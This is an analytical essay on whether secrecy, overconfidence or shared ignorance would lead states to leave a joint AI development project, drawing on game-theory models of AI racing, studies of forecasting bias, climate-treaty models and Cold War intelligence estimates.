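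Secrecy matters once a state can choose whether to become stronger. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. A rival that can see the investment can deter it by threatening to attack before the new weapons are ready. But if the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapons only once they are ready. Knowing this, the rival may attack without firm evidence, even when the suspected state is not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

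The members of a joint project could face a similar difficulty over secret national programmes. They might accurately estimate how often a state in a partner's position would cheat and still be unable to tell whether this partner was cheating. If proof would come only after the partner was too far ahead to catch, they might leave the project or expel the partner on suspicion alone. Honest members would have reason to want inspections, since they would otherwise suffer from suspicions they could not disprove.

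### A head start that nobody sees

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how quickly competitors must detect cheating for restraint to last. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

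They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, when the two firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance only as fast as safety does. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader may eventually slow down to let it. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up profits by slowing down and escapes the danger only briefly, whereas a firm whose rival will match its restraint can avoid the danger altogether.

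A worked case shows the size of these effects. Let a firm's profits grow at a rate of α = 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of β = 1 with its rival's. The firms discount future profits at a rate of r = 3, and safety advances at speed g = 0.5. Whenever AI is ahead of safety, disaster arrives at a constant rate of λ = 0.75. The formulas in Fudenberg and Koh then put the range in which both patterns are equilibria between

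(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1,

so a rate of 0.75 falls inside it. For firms that start level with safety, the two patterns are worth, as multiples of their initial rate of profit,

pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.40

racing: 1 ÷ (r − α + β + λ) = 1 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 0.364.

Both firms do better by pacing. If each could see the other's progress immediately, neither would speed up, because its rival would start racing at once and both would end up with 0.364.

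Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new capability. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains ground for the whole of this lag, L, while its rival is still pacing. When the rival finds out, it races too, but neither firm can exceed full speed, so the lead of (1 − g) × L never closes. In the worked case, cheating is worth

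0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25L).

The value of cheating is 0.364 with no lag, the same as the value of an ordinary race. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.27. Joint pacing is an equilibrium only up to that point, because with a longer lag each firm would gain by cheating.

The tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. Keeping the other numbers the same, the formulas from Fudenberg and Koh give these results:

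| Rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Value of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | any |

Below a rate of 0.50, faster detection would not help, because both firms would rather race than pace. At 1.00 or above, even a long delay in detection would not end pacing, because the danger alone deters cheating. Detection therefore matters most between these rates, where the firms fear a race enough to want restraint but would still cheat if unobserved.

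Secrecy can do this damage in the model even if neither firm is wrong about its rival. A firm may know that its rival has kept to the agreed pace so far and still expect it to cheat, because the rival would benefit from cheating. This is the clearest support for the view that secrecy matters because it hinders detection. But the model assumes that the firms start level and both know it, so it cannot show that initial doubt about who is ahead is harmless.

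The result does not apply directly to a joint project, because the players in the model are profit-maximising firms that run separate programmes and have no joint benefits to divide. Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The nearest equivalent to cheating would be a member that secretly built its own system while still taking part in the project. The model's time units do not correspond to months, so inspectors cannot use the figure of 0.27 as a target.

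Two other differences between the model and a joint AI project have opposite implications for cooperation. In the model, a firm loses only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, and governments might count more of that harm than firms do. But a lead in the model raises a firm's profits without ever deciding the race. If a hidden head start could decide who reached superintelligence first, the partners' threat to start racing once they discovered it might not deter anyone, because their response could come too late.

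The two possible harms of secrecy call for different kinds of openness. If the problem is a mistaken estimate of who is stronger, members need a credible comparison of their capabilities when they set or renew their shares. To prevent a hidden head start, they would need to keep seeing one another's unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators track their internal research, which would shorten or remove the lag.

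## The view that leaders are overconfident whatever they are told

Access to a partner's unreleased work helps only if leaders change their minds when they see it. Many psychologists, and some political scientists, doubt that leaders would do so enough. On this view, even a government that knew a good deal about its partners would overrate its chances of winning alone, because the error comes from how people judge evidence and how organisations choose among plans. Fearon set such errors aside because he wanted to explain wars between rational states.

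### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three errors that earlier research had often treated as one. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, overplacement is overrating one's rank among others, and overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are right.

Overplacement leads most directly to exit, because a state's odds of winning alone depend on its rank in the race. Overestimation may not change how a state judges those odds. A government might think its engineers need two years when they need four, but if it makes the same mistake about its rivals' engineers, its view of who will finish first stays the same. It would still underestimate the cost of going alone, which makes leaving look better than it is.

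Overprecision pushes probabilities away from 50%, which can drive members with large shares out and keep those with small shares in. In the example with two members and fixed shares of 50, a state whose evidence supports odds of 57% should expect 42 from leaving, so it should stay. If it believes its odds are 90%, it expects 75 and leaves. A state that believes its odds are 10% when its evidence supports 32% stays, as it should. But the small founders in the Forethought plan had a threshold of only about 17%. One of them with odds of 32% would gain by leaving, yet it would stay if it believed its odds were 10%.

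Overplacement can result from sound reasoning. In the course notes *Overconfidence*, Collins gives the example of someone who expects everyone to score about 70% on a test and then learns that their own score was 90%. The test was probably easier than expected, so others probably did better too. But the person's own skill or luck may explain part of their high score, so they should raise their estimate for the others only partway to 90%. They then believe that they beat the others, even if everyone scored 90%.

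A state whose AI programme had just gone unexpectedly well would be in the same position, because it would see its own success directly but could only guess how well its partners had done. This part of overplacement comes from missing facts, so it should shrink once the partners show their results. The view that leaders are overconfident whatever they are told has to rest on errors that would remain after the results were shared.

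### Contests of skill

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports an experiment in which people decided in each round whether to enter a market. The top-ranked entrants, up to a set number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for two winners, seven entrants would break even as a group. Chance decided the ranks in some rounds, and a test of skill or knowledge decided them in others. The players took the test only after making all their decisions.

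More people entered when skill decided the ranks. Most entrants expected to make a profit themselves but expected entrants as a group to lose money. Excess entry was greatest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings. Camerer and Lovallo call this error "reference group neglect", meaning that the volunteers thought about their own skill and forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

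A government could easily make this mistake about an AI race. Its laboratory might be far better than the average national programme, but the government would be competing only with the few other states that could afford to race.

The result depends on how hard the contest looks. Collins reports that Moore and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2007 and found that too many players entered when the industry looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked difficult. Building superintelligence is presumably very hard, which suggests that states would underrate their chances and stay in a joint project. But a government that thought it only needed to buy more chips might see the task as easy. Both experiments also used small stakes and players who were accountable to no one, so they show a tendency in individuals but don't show how large it would be in a government.

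### Officials and analysts

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, is the largest study of officials. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges and similar institutions. They estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These are the errors in the example of overprecision above.

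Friedman scored each official by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Anyone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit to their scores. All nineteen groups that took part were overconfident, more so about forecasts than about facts.

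In one part of the study, Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that one group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others the same question with the groups reversed. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, which Friedman attributes to people's tendency to believe whatever statement they are asked to consider. If two members of a joint project each asked only "would we win alone?", the same tendency might make their estimates add up to 110%. That is well below the 130% limit in the earlier example, so this bias alone would not break up the project.

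The officials answered quickly, and nothing depended on their answers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) instead examined forecasts that analysts made as part of their work. It compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, written over about six years by a division that covered the Middle East and Africa, with what happened. Mandel, writing in *Policy Options*, says that 94% of the forecasts pointed in the right direction, leaving out those that gave even odds. When analysts put the chance of an event at 75%, it happened about 75% of the time. Their errors were small, and mostly came from being too uncertain, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy-makers. Mandel thinks the analysts were careful because they had to answer for their mistakes.

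A forecast about winning an AI race would probably not be as good. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that many may have been easy. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts did worst on forecasts of five years or more, when they held strong theories and did not feel accountable. A government considering leaving the project might well have to forecast several years ahead, and its advisers might hold strong theories about whether chips or algorithms would decide the race.

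*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared scientists' predictions about trials they led with the results, whereas neither of the earlier studies asked people to judge their own projects. On average, the scientists gave their trials a 59.6% chance of achieving the main scientific result, and 43.3% achieved it. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but only 13.4% did. A government in a race would need to make similar predictions about its own project, although an error about schedules would distort its estimate of its solo odds only if it was more optimistic about its own schedule than about its rivals'.

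### Why the chosen plan is often overrated

A government can become overconfident even if its analysts are unbiased. Dan Altman (2015) calls one way this happens "the strategist's curse". Leaders compare several plans whose merits they can only estimate, and choose the one that looks best. A plan can look best because it is good or because they have overrated it, so the plan they choose tends to be overrated, as with the winner's curse in auctions.

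Suppose a member of the two-member project has three plans for going alone, each with a true 50% chance of winning. Its analysts' estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%, so they are right on average. With one plan, the government would see an estimate above its 65% threshold one time in three. With three plans and independent errors, at least one estimate exceeds the threshold about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), and the highest estimate averages 63%. The more plans the government considers, the more likely it is to leave by mistake, unless its analysts make the same error about all of them.

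The same thing happens across members. Suppose a project has five members, each with a fixed share of 20 and a 20% chance of winning alone against the other four. If leaving has a cost of 15, it is worthwhile only for a member whose odds are above 35%. Each member's estimate of its own odds is correct eight times in ten, 20 points too high one time in ten and 20 points too low one time in ten.

A member that believes its odds are 40% expects 25 from leaving and goes, although leaving is really worth only 5. Any one member has a 10% chance of making this mistake, but the chance that at least one of the five makes it is

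1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The members' estimates are right on average, but the project needs all five to stay, so its survival depends on the member that overestimates the most. An observer who looked only at states that left would conclude that governments were badly biased.

A careful government could allow for this. Suppose it knows that one member in ten truly has odds of 40%, while the other nine have 20%. It will then get an estimate of 40% in two ways: it is strong and has judged itself correctly (0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases), or it is ordinary and has overrated itself (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%). On average, the true odds behind such an estimate are

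(8 × 40% + 9 × 20%) ÷ 17 ≈ 29%.

Properly weighed, the government's evidence supports an estimate of only 29%. This is below 35%, so the government should stay. If it takes the estimate of 40% at face value, it is overconfident in the strict sense, because 40% is more than its evidence supports. Secrecy makes the problem worse by making the estimates less accurate, but a government that discounted its most favorable estimates would avoid most of the harm.

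### Players who miss what a rival's strength implies

Overconfidence can also arise when leaders start with correct beliefs about a rival. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, considers two players who each have either high resources or none, with equal probability, and know only their own. In peace, each keeps what it has. In war, the winner takes everything that both had, minus a cost. Players with equal resources are equally likely to win, and a rich player has a more than 50% chance of beating a poor one.

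Let high resources be worth 100, the cost be 5 and a rich player's chance against a poor one be 90%. Half the time a rich player faces another rich player, with a 50% chance of winning 195. The other half of the time it faces a poor one, with a 90% chance of winning 95. War is therefore worth

½ × 50% × 195 + ½ × 90% × 95 = 91.5,

which is less than the 100 it keeps in peace. Now suppose that the player knows its average chance of winning (70%) and the average spoils (145), but does not notice that the larger spoils come with the stronger opponent. It multiplies the averages, gets 101.5, and prefers war. Serena proves that this neglect always raises the expected value of war when a stronger rival is both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. Partial neglect has a smaller effect. In this example, the player would have to miss more than 85% of the connection before it preferred war.

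The result does not apply to a race for a fixed prize. If winning is worth 100 whoever the rival is, a member that works with averages still gets the correct estimate. Serena's error would matter only if the winner gained more from defeating a strong rival, for example by taking over its chips, researchers and customers.

The broader habit of ignoring what others' choices reveal can also make a break-up either more or less likely. Where ending the project takes both members' consent, the habit would make a member with the secret training method agree to a break-up that a rational member would refuse. But in the example of programmes with possible hidden flaws, it would keep a member with a sound programme in the project, because leaving looked worthwhile only to a member who considered what the other's choices reveal. Serena adds that the basic model, which leaves out the players' choices,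 makes no testable predictions about how they behave.

### From overconfidence to exit

All this evidence concerns false beliefs, which do not always change decisions. Wargames provide the best evidence that they can. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment they published in 2006, in which people at linked computers played leaders in a dispute. The men, though not the women, overrated their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

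Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people in a game may just have been trying to win. In their 2012 experiment, they gave 130 men three invented crises (a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America) and asked each what he would do as US president. He could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and he then rated how likely his choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies. But nobody could say whether a policy would have worked in an invented crisis, so the experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence. Each man also rated his policy after choosing it, so some may have become confident because they had chosen force.

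*The Rubicon Theory of War* makes a similar point about real crises. It uses psychological experiments, in which people became more prone to bias once they had made a decision, to explain why states that are fearful in peacetime become overconfident on the eve of war. If this is right, a government might decide to leave a joint project for reasons such as domestic politics or distrust of its partners, and only then convince itself that it would win. Its confident statements on departure would be poor evidence of why it left.

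Historical evidence is a weak test for the same reason. A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. That does not show how often false optimism preceded crises that ended peacefully. If leaders are nearly always overconfident, something else must explain why one project breaks up and another survives, such as differences in members' shares or in what they would lose by leaving. Overconfidence would still make exits more common, because every member would leave on weaker evidence than it should.

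### What organisations and feedback can correct

Governments decide through agencies and committees, which may catch individuals' errors. The Canadian forecasts suggest that careful analysts can avoid overconfidence when they have to answer for their work. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Leaders can also ignore their analysts. Friedman cites as an example the Bush administration's decision to invade Iraq, which rested on an intuition that the US military could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

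According to Friedman, group discussion can reduce individual bias when members are diverse but make it more extreme when they are like-minded. In a laboratory study of investment decisions, Renerte, Hausfeld and Twardawski (2020) found that groups with more overconfident members invested too much when they thought they could "beat the odds". The effect was much weaker in standard gambles. Leaders considering going alone in AI would probably also believe that their skill could improve their chances. A cabinet of people who had risen by backing national technology might therefore do little to correct a leader's overconfidence.

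Feedback can reduce excessive certainty. Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a text about how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them two minutes on average to read. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). This is a real improvement, though still worse than answering 50% to everything. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

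*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may simply make them underconfident. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from an experiment with 69 junior doctors, in which feedback made them less confident in the diagnoses they had got right but not in those they had got wrong. A general warning about overconfidence could likewise persuade a state with a real lead to stay in a joint project when it could expect to do better alone.

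These experiments tested feedback on certainty, but a government that overrates its rank may need different information. If it overrates itself because it knows its own programme best, it needs to see its partners' results. If it has picked the plan it overrated most, it needs a second estimate from analysts who didn't work on the first. In the example with three plans, the first estimate for the chosen plan averaged 63%, while an independent second estimate would average 50%.

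## The view that ignorance keeps members together

On a fourth view, accurate beliefs can break up a joint project, whereas the views discussed so far treat them as helpful, or at worst as hard to instil. States that cannot tell who is ahead have good reason to share the prize. A government that checks its estimate may find that it really is far ahead, which gives it less reason to share.

### How accurate news can break up a project

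Suppose the two members in the earlier example, with fixed shares of 50 and a cost of 15 for going alone, know nothing about who is stronger. Each puts its solo odds at 50%, expects 50 − 15 = 35 from leaving, and stays. A test that both trust then shows that the true odds are 80% and 20%. The leader now expects 80 − 15 = 65 alone, so it leaves, and its partner now expects only 20 − 15 = 5.

Neither member was overconfident or hid anything. Before the test, each had an even chance of turning out to be the leader. Each could therefore expect (65 + 5) ÷ 2 = 35 if the test went ahead and 50 if it did not, so both would have voted against it.

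If the members can renegotiate their shares, the same news does not break up the project. The leader needs at least 65 to stay and its partner needs at least 5, which leaves 30 of the 100 to divide between them. Splitting that surplus evenly gives the leader 80 and its partner 20. Before the test, each member still expects 50 on average, although a cautious government might prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 80 or 20.

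The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whether the members can change their shares. If they can, some division always satisfies both once they know the true odds, because their beliefs then add up to 100%, below the 130% limit. With fixed equal shares, the project breaks up if the test puts either member's odds above 65%, so odds of 60% and 40% would not end it. The test could even save a project in which both members wrongly believed their odds were 70%, as long as the true odds were fairly even.

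### Climate treaties behind a veil of uncertainty

Economists have studied a similar effect in climate treaties. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn how each will be affected. Early negotiation therefore helps, and better scientific information may do more harm than good. Later work calls this shared ignorance a "veil of uncertainty".

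Na and Shin's model has three countries. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extend it to any number. Each country benefits from everyone's emission cuts and pays for its own:

payoff = benefit rate × total cuts − ½ × (own cuts)².

A country outside the treaty cuts by an amount equal to its own benefit rate. Each member cuts by the sum of all the members' rates, which maximises their combined payoff. The treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

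Suppose the three countries have benefit rates of 1, 2 and 3, but none knows which rate is its own, so each expects a rate of 2. In a treaty of all three, each cuts by 6 and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would cut by 2 while the others cut by 4 each, so it would also expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. The model assumes that an indifferent country stays, so the treaty holds and is worth 54 in total.

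If the countries learn their rates before they decide whether to join, the one with a rate of 1 gets 18 − 18 = 0 from the full treaty and 10.5 from leaving, so it leaves. No treaty between two of the countries is stable either, and the three end up with a total of 29.

Without information, the treaty survives only because of the rule about ties. Members have a clearer reason to stay if countries decide on membership first and learn their rates before choosing their cuts, which Finus and Pintassilgo call partial learning. Staying is then worth 18 on average and leaving 17. But the model does not let countries reconsider their membership once they have learned their rates. A sovereign state in a joint AI project could do so, so the result may not justify signing up members first and testing them later.

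Payments between members give all three countries a reason to stay in the treaty, even when everyone has full information. Leaving is worth 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to them, a total of 51, while the treaty is worth 54, so the surplus is 3. Finus and Pintassilgo use a scheme that gives each member what it would get by leaving plus a share of this surplus. With an equal split, the countries receive 11.5, 19 and 23.5. The country with the most to gain from emission cuts pays 12.5, nearly all of it to the country with the least to gain. Renegotiable shares have the same effect in an AI project.

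In the model, with four or more countries, the stable coalition has three members if countries join before they learn their rates, but only two if they already know their rates and cannot pay each other. Allowing payments brings it back to three. With nine or more countries, payments make informed coalitions larger than uninformed ones, because countries that differ more gain more by coordinating their cuts. With ten or more, full information with payments also gives a higher total payoff than no information.

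The harm also depends on what the countries are uncertain about. If they do not know how large the benefits of emission cuts are, but know that all will benefit equally, learning the truth leaves them as similar as before. The coalition keeps its three members and their payoffs rise. For an AI project, this suggests that news about the value of advanced AI would be less divisive than news about who was closest to building it.

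Other economists have also qualified Na and Shin's result. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extends their model to many countries and finds that negotiating before or after learning makes no significant difference. Dellink and Finus use a richer model in *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012), where world regions differ and can pay each other, and reach much more favourable conclusions about learning. In *The role of uncertainty and learning* (2013), Finus and Pintassilgo describe the conditions under which ignorance helps as "the exception rather than the rule".

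These models apply to AI only in part, because a state that left an AI project could not free-ride on the others' efforts. Finus and Pintassilgo point out that their results concern cooperation that benefits outsiders. Where cooperation harms outsiders, countries have strong incentives to join, and usually all of them do. A joint project that was likely to win a winner-take-all race would harm those outside it, so it might keep its members better than a climate treaty would. The argument still applies in one respect, which is that information can make members unequal, and terms written for equals may then fail.

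Ignorance may also make a project harder to start. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in an earlier version of *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, mention a contrary result by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. A trade reform that would benefit a country overall can fail because people favour the status quo when they do not know whether they will be among the winners. In an AI project, such a bias would help keep existing members in but also discourage states from joining.

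### Races in which rivals know each other's strength

A separate group of models concerns whether openness makes a technology race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, studied competitors that can move faster by neglecting safety. They found that a race between bitter rivals can be more dangerous when everyone's capability is public than when each competitor knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, trace this finding partly to the strong assumption that the competitor with the best performance always wins, whereas their own model allows luck to affect the outcome.

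Two states each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a known maximum. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, then

state 1's chance of winning = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

The number m is decisiveness, or how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning the race. When m is 0, each side has an even chance whatever the lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 5, and 98% when m is 20.

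The winner deploys its technology. At a safety level of 0.7, deployment succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%. A disaster leaves both states with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to the loser, so at an enmity of 0.9 the loser gets 0.1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They prove that the race is never more dangerous when states know nothing than when each knows only its own capability. A state that knows nothing has an even chance of being ahead and cannot tell whether cutting safety would help it, so it is reluctant to take the risk.

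Making both capabilities public can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between them. This is easiest to see in the extreme case where any lead in performance decides the race. The leader then has to give up safety until its rival could overtake it only by taking so much risk that winning would be worth no more to the rival than losing. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader whose capability is 0.9 above its rival's can keep complete safety. If the gap is 0.45, the leader cuts its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is 0.09, the chance of disaster is 90%.

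A state that knows only its own capability cannot adjust to the gap between itself and its rivals. Weak states cut safety the most because they suspect they are behind. Openness about capability would calm a weak state that is too far behind to catch up, but it would alarm a strong state whose rival is close behind.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In the main simulation, enmity is 0.9, the maximum capability is 1.44, and m runs from 0 to 20. Public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At an m of 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 has a 77% chance of winning. When m is close to 0, states gain so little from cutting safety that neither does it.

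Enmity and the spread of capabilities matter too. In the extreme case where any lead decides the race, the formulas in Emery-Xu and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | States know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 0% | 27% | 19% |

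Openness doubles the danger when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely, but reduces it when enmity is low. Enmity in this model also covers how much a state loses by coming second, so in a winner-take-all race it would be close to 1 even between former partners who are still friendly.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure people are of the path to the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it then spent far more on the bomb. By this standard, an AI race would be more decisive if states expected to win by enlarging systems they already knew how to build than if they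 still needed a new idea.

Their historical evidence on secrecy is weaker. They cite South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. That fits the model, but the same thing could have happened if its rivals had other reasons not to build a bomb.

### From safety cuts to exits

The race models measure how much safety states give up, not whether they leave a joint project. In these models, both states race from the start and cannot stay out, merge their programmes or bargain over shares. The models still show what disclosure might do after a break-up, when former partners are racing each other. They also help explain why disclosure would affect a project and a race in nearly opposite ways.

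News that rivals are close in capability makes a race more dangerous, but it keeps both members in a project with fixed equal shares. The project is threatened when members learn that they are far apart. The race models imply that this news is even more harmful to the project, because a member that learns it is far ahead can expect to race safely, so the fear of an accident no longer deters it from leaving. A member that learns its partner is close behind has to expect a reckless race, which gives it another reason to stay.

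The effect of decisiveness can also reverse. In the earlier example of the secret training method, each member has an even chance of having the method and holds a fixed share of 50. Changing the advantage that the method gives shows how often the project would survive:

| Chance that a member with the method beats one without it | Neither knows who has the method | Each knows only whether it has the method itself | Both know everything |
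|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | always | always | always |
| 75% | always | always | half the time |
| 90% | always | one time in four | half the time |

If a member's odds are 75% when only it has the method, then a member that has the method but does not know whether its partner does estimates its odds at 62.5%. This is just under the 65% threshold, so it stays, assuming it expects its partner to stay too. If everything is public and only one member has the method, that member knows its odds are 75% and leaves. Secrecy therefore keeps the project together in this case.

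If the method's advantage is 90%, as in the original example, a member that has the method leaves whether or not its partner also has it. Openness would keep two such members together. Secrecy therefore helps keep members together when the advantage is between 65% and 80%, and openness helps when it is above 80%. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, openness is safer at low decisiveness and more dangerous at high decisiveness. Their finding about decisiveness is not a guide to preventing exits.

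If members could renegotiate their shares, every row of the last column would read "always". The case for ignorance is therefore strongest when the project's charter fixes the shares and the advantage at stake is moderate.

The column in which neither member knows anything looks best, but that condition is the hardest to achieve. A government can hardly avoid learning whether its own laboratories have found a better training method, even if it does not know how far ahead that puts it. Ignorance also protects the project only if governments treat it as a reason to put their odds near 50%. Two overconfident governments that knew nothing might each still put their odds at 70%, and both would leave.

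Even members that started out completely ignorant of who was ahead would be tempted to find out. In the example with true odds of 80% and 20%, suppose that one member secretly finds out, perhaps by spying. Half the time it learns that it is ahead, so it leaves and expects 65. Otherwise it says nothing and keeps its share of 50. Its average is therefore 57.5, compared with 50 if neither member finds out. Its partner's average falls to 27.5, but would rise to 35 if the partner found out too. Each member therefore does better by finding out, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each averages 35 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither did.

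## How accurately have states judged rivals' technology?

Governments have often had to estimate a rival's progress on a new technology, and later evidence sometimes shows how wrong they were. The best records are American, because the United States has declassified many of its Cold War estimates of Soviet weapons. Satellite photographs and other sources have since revealed much of what the Soviet Union had. These were estimates of an enemy, so partners in a joint AI project might make smaller errors.

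The direction of an error matters as much as its size. A state that underrates its rivals or overrates itself overestimates its chances of succeeding alone, so leaving the joint project looks better than it should. Overrating rivals makes leaving look worse than it should.

### Overrated rivals

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. Two of them, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this fear drove the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In its peak year, the project took 0.4% of US GDP. But Germany had decided against a similar effort in June 1942, because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to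 affect the war, and the country was short of materials and workers.

The Allies learned how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb from the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a German physicist's papers showing that the research was still at an early stage. In April 1945 the mission reached the village of Haigerloch and dismantled an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. The CIA historian Steury (2005) remarks in passing in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, had been on the verge of building a bomb, which is hard to believe given the state of the reactor.

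The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, but their fear was reasonable because Germany had a head start in fission, excellent physicists and a secret programme. By the time better evidence arrived, the Manhattan Project was close to producing a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no significant bomb programme, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

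In the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, American analysts overestimated how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would have. In 1955, they forecast nearly 800 by 1960. *Are you really in a race?* notes that the Soviet Union built only 93 of its M-4 bombers, though this leaves out its other heavy bomber, the Tu-95. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the error to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival will do what one's own side would do. The United States relied on long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet too, although it had little experience with them. American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped to correct the estimates.

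The "missile gap" is the best documented of these errors. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials then feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, compares the forecasts with what analysts later found. In the main national estimate of February 1960, US analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it had 4.

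Forecasts for mid-1963 fell as evidence came in, though the Air Force's remained much higher than the rest:

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Later count | 91 | 91 |

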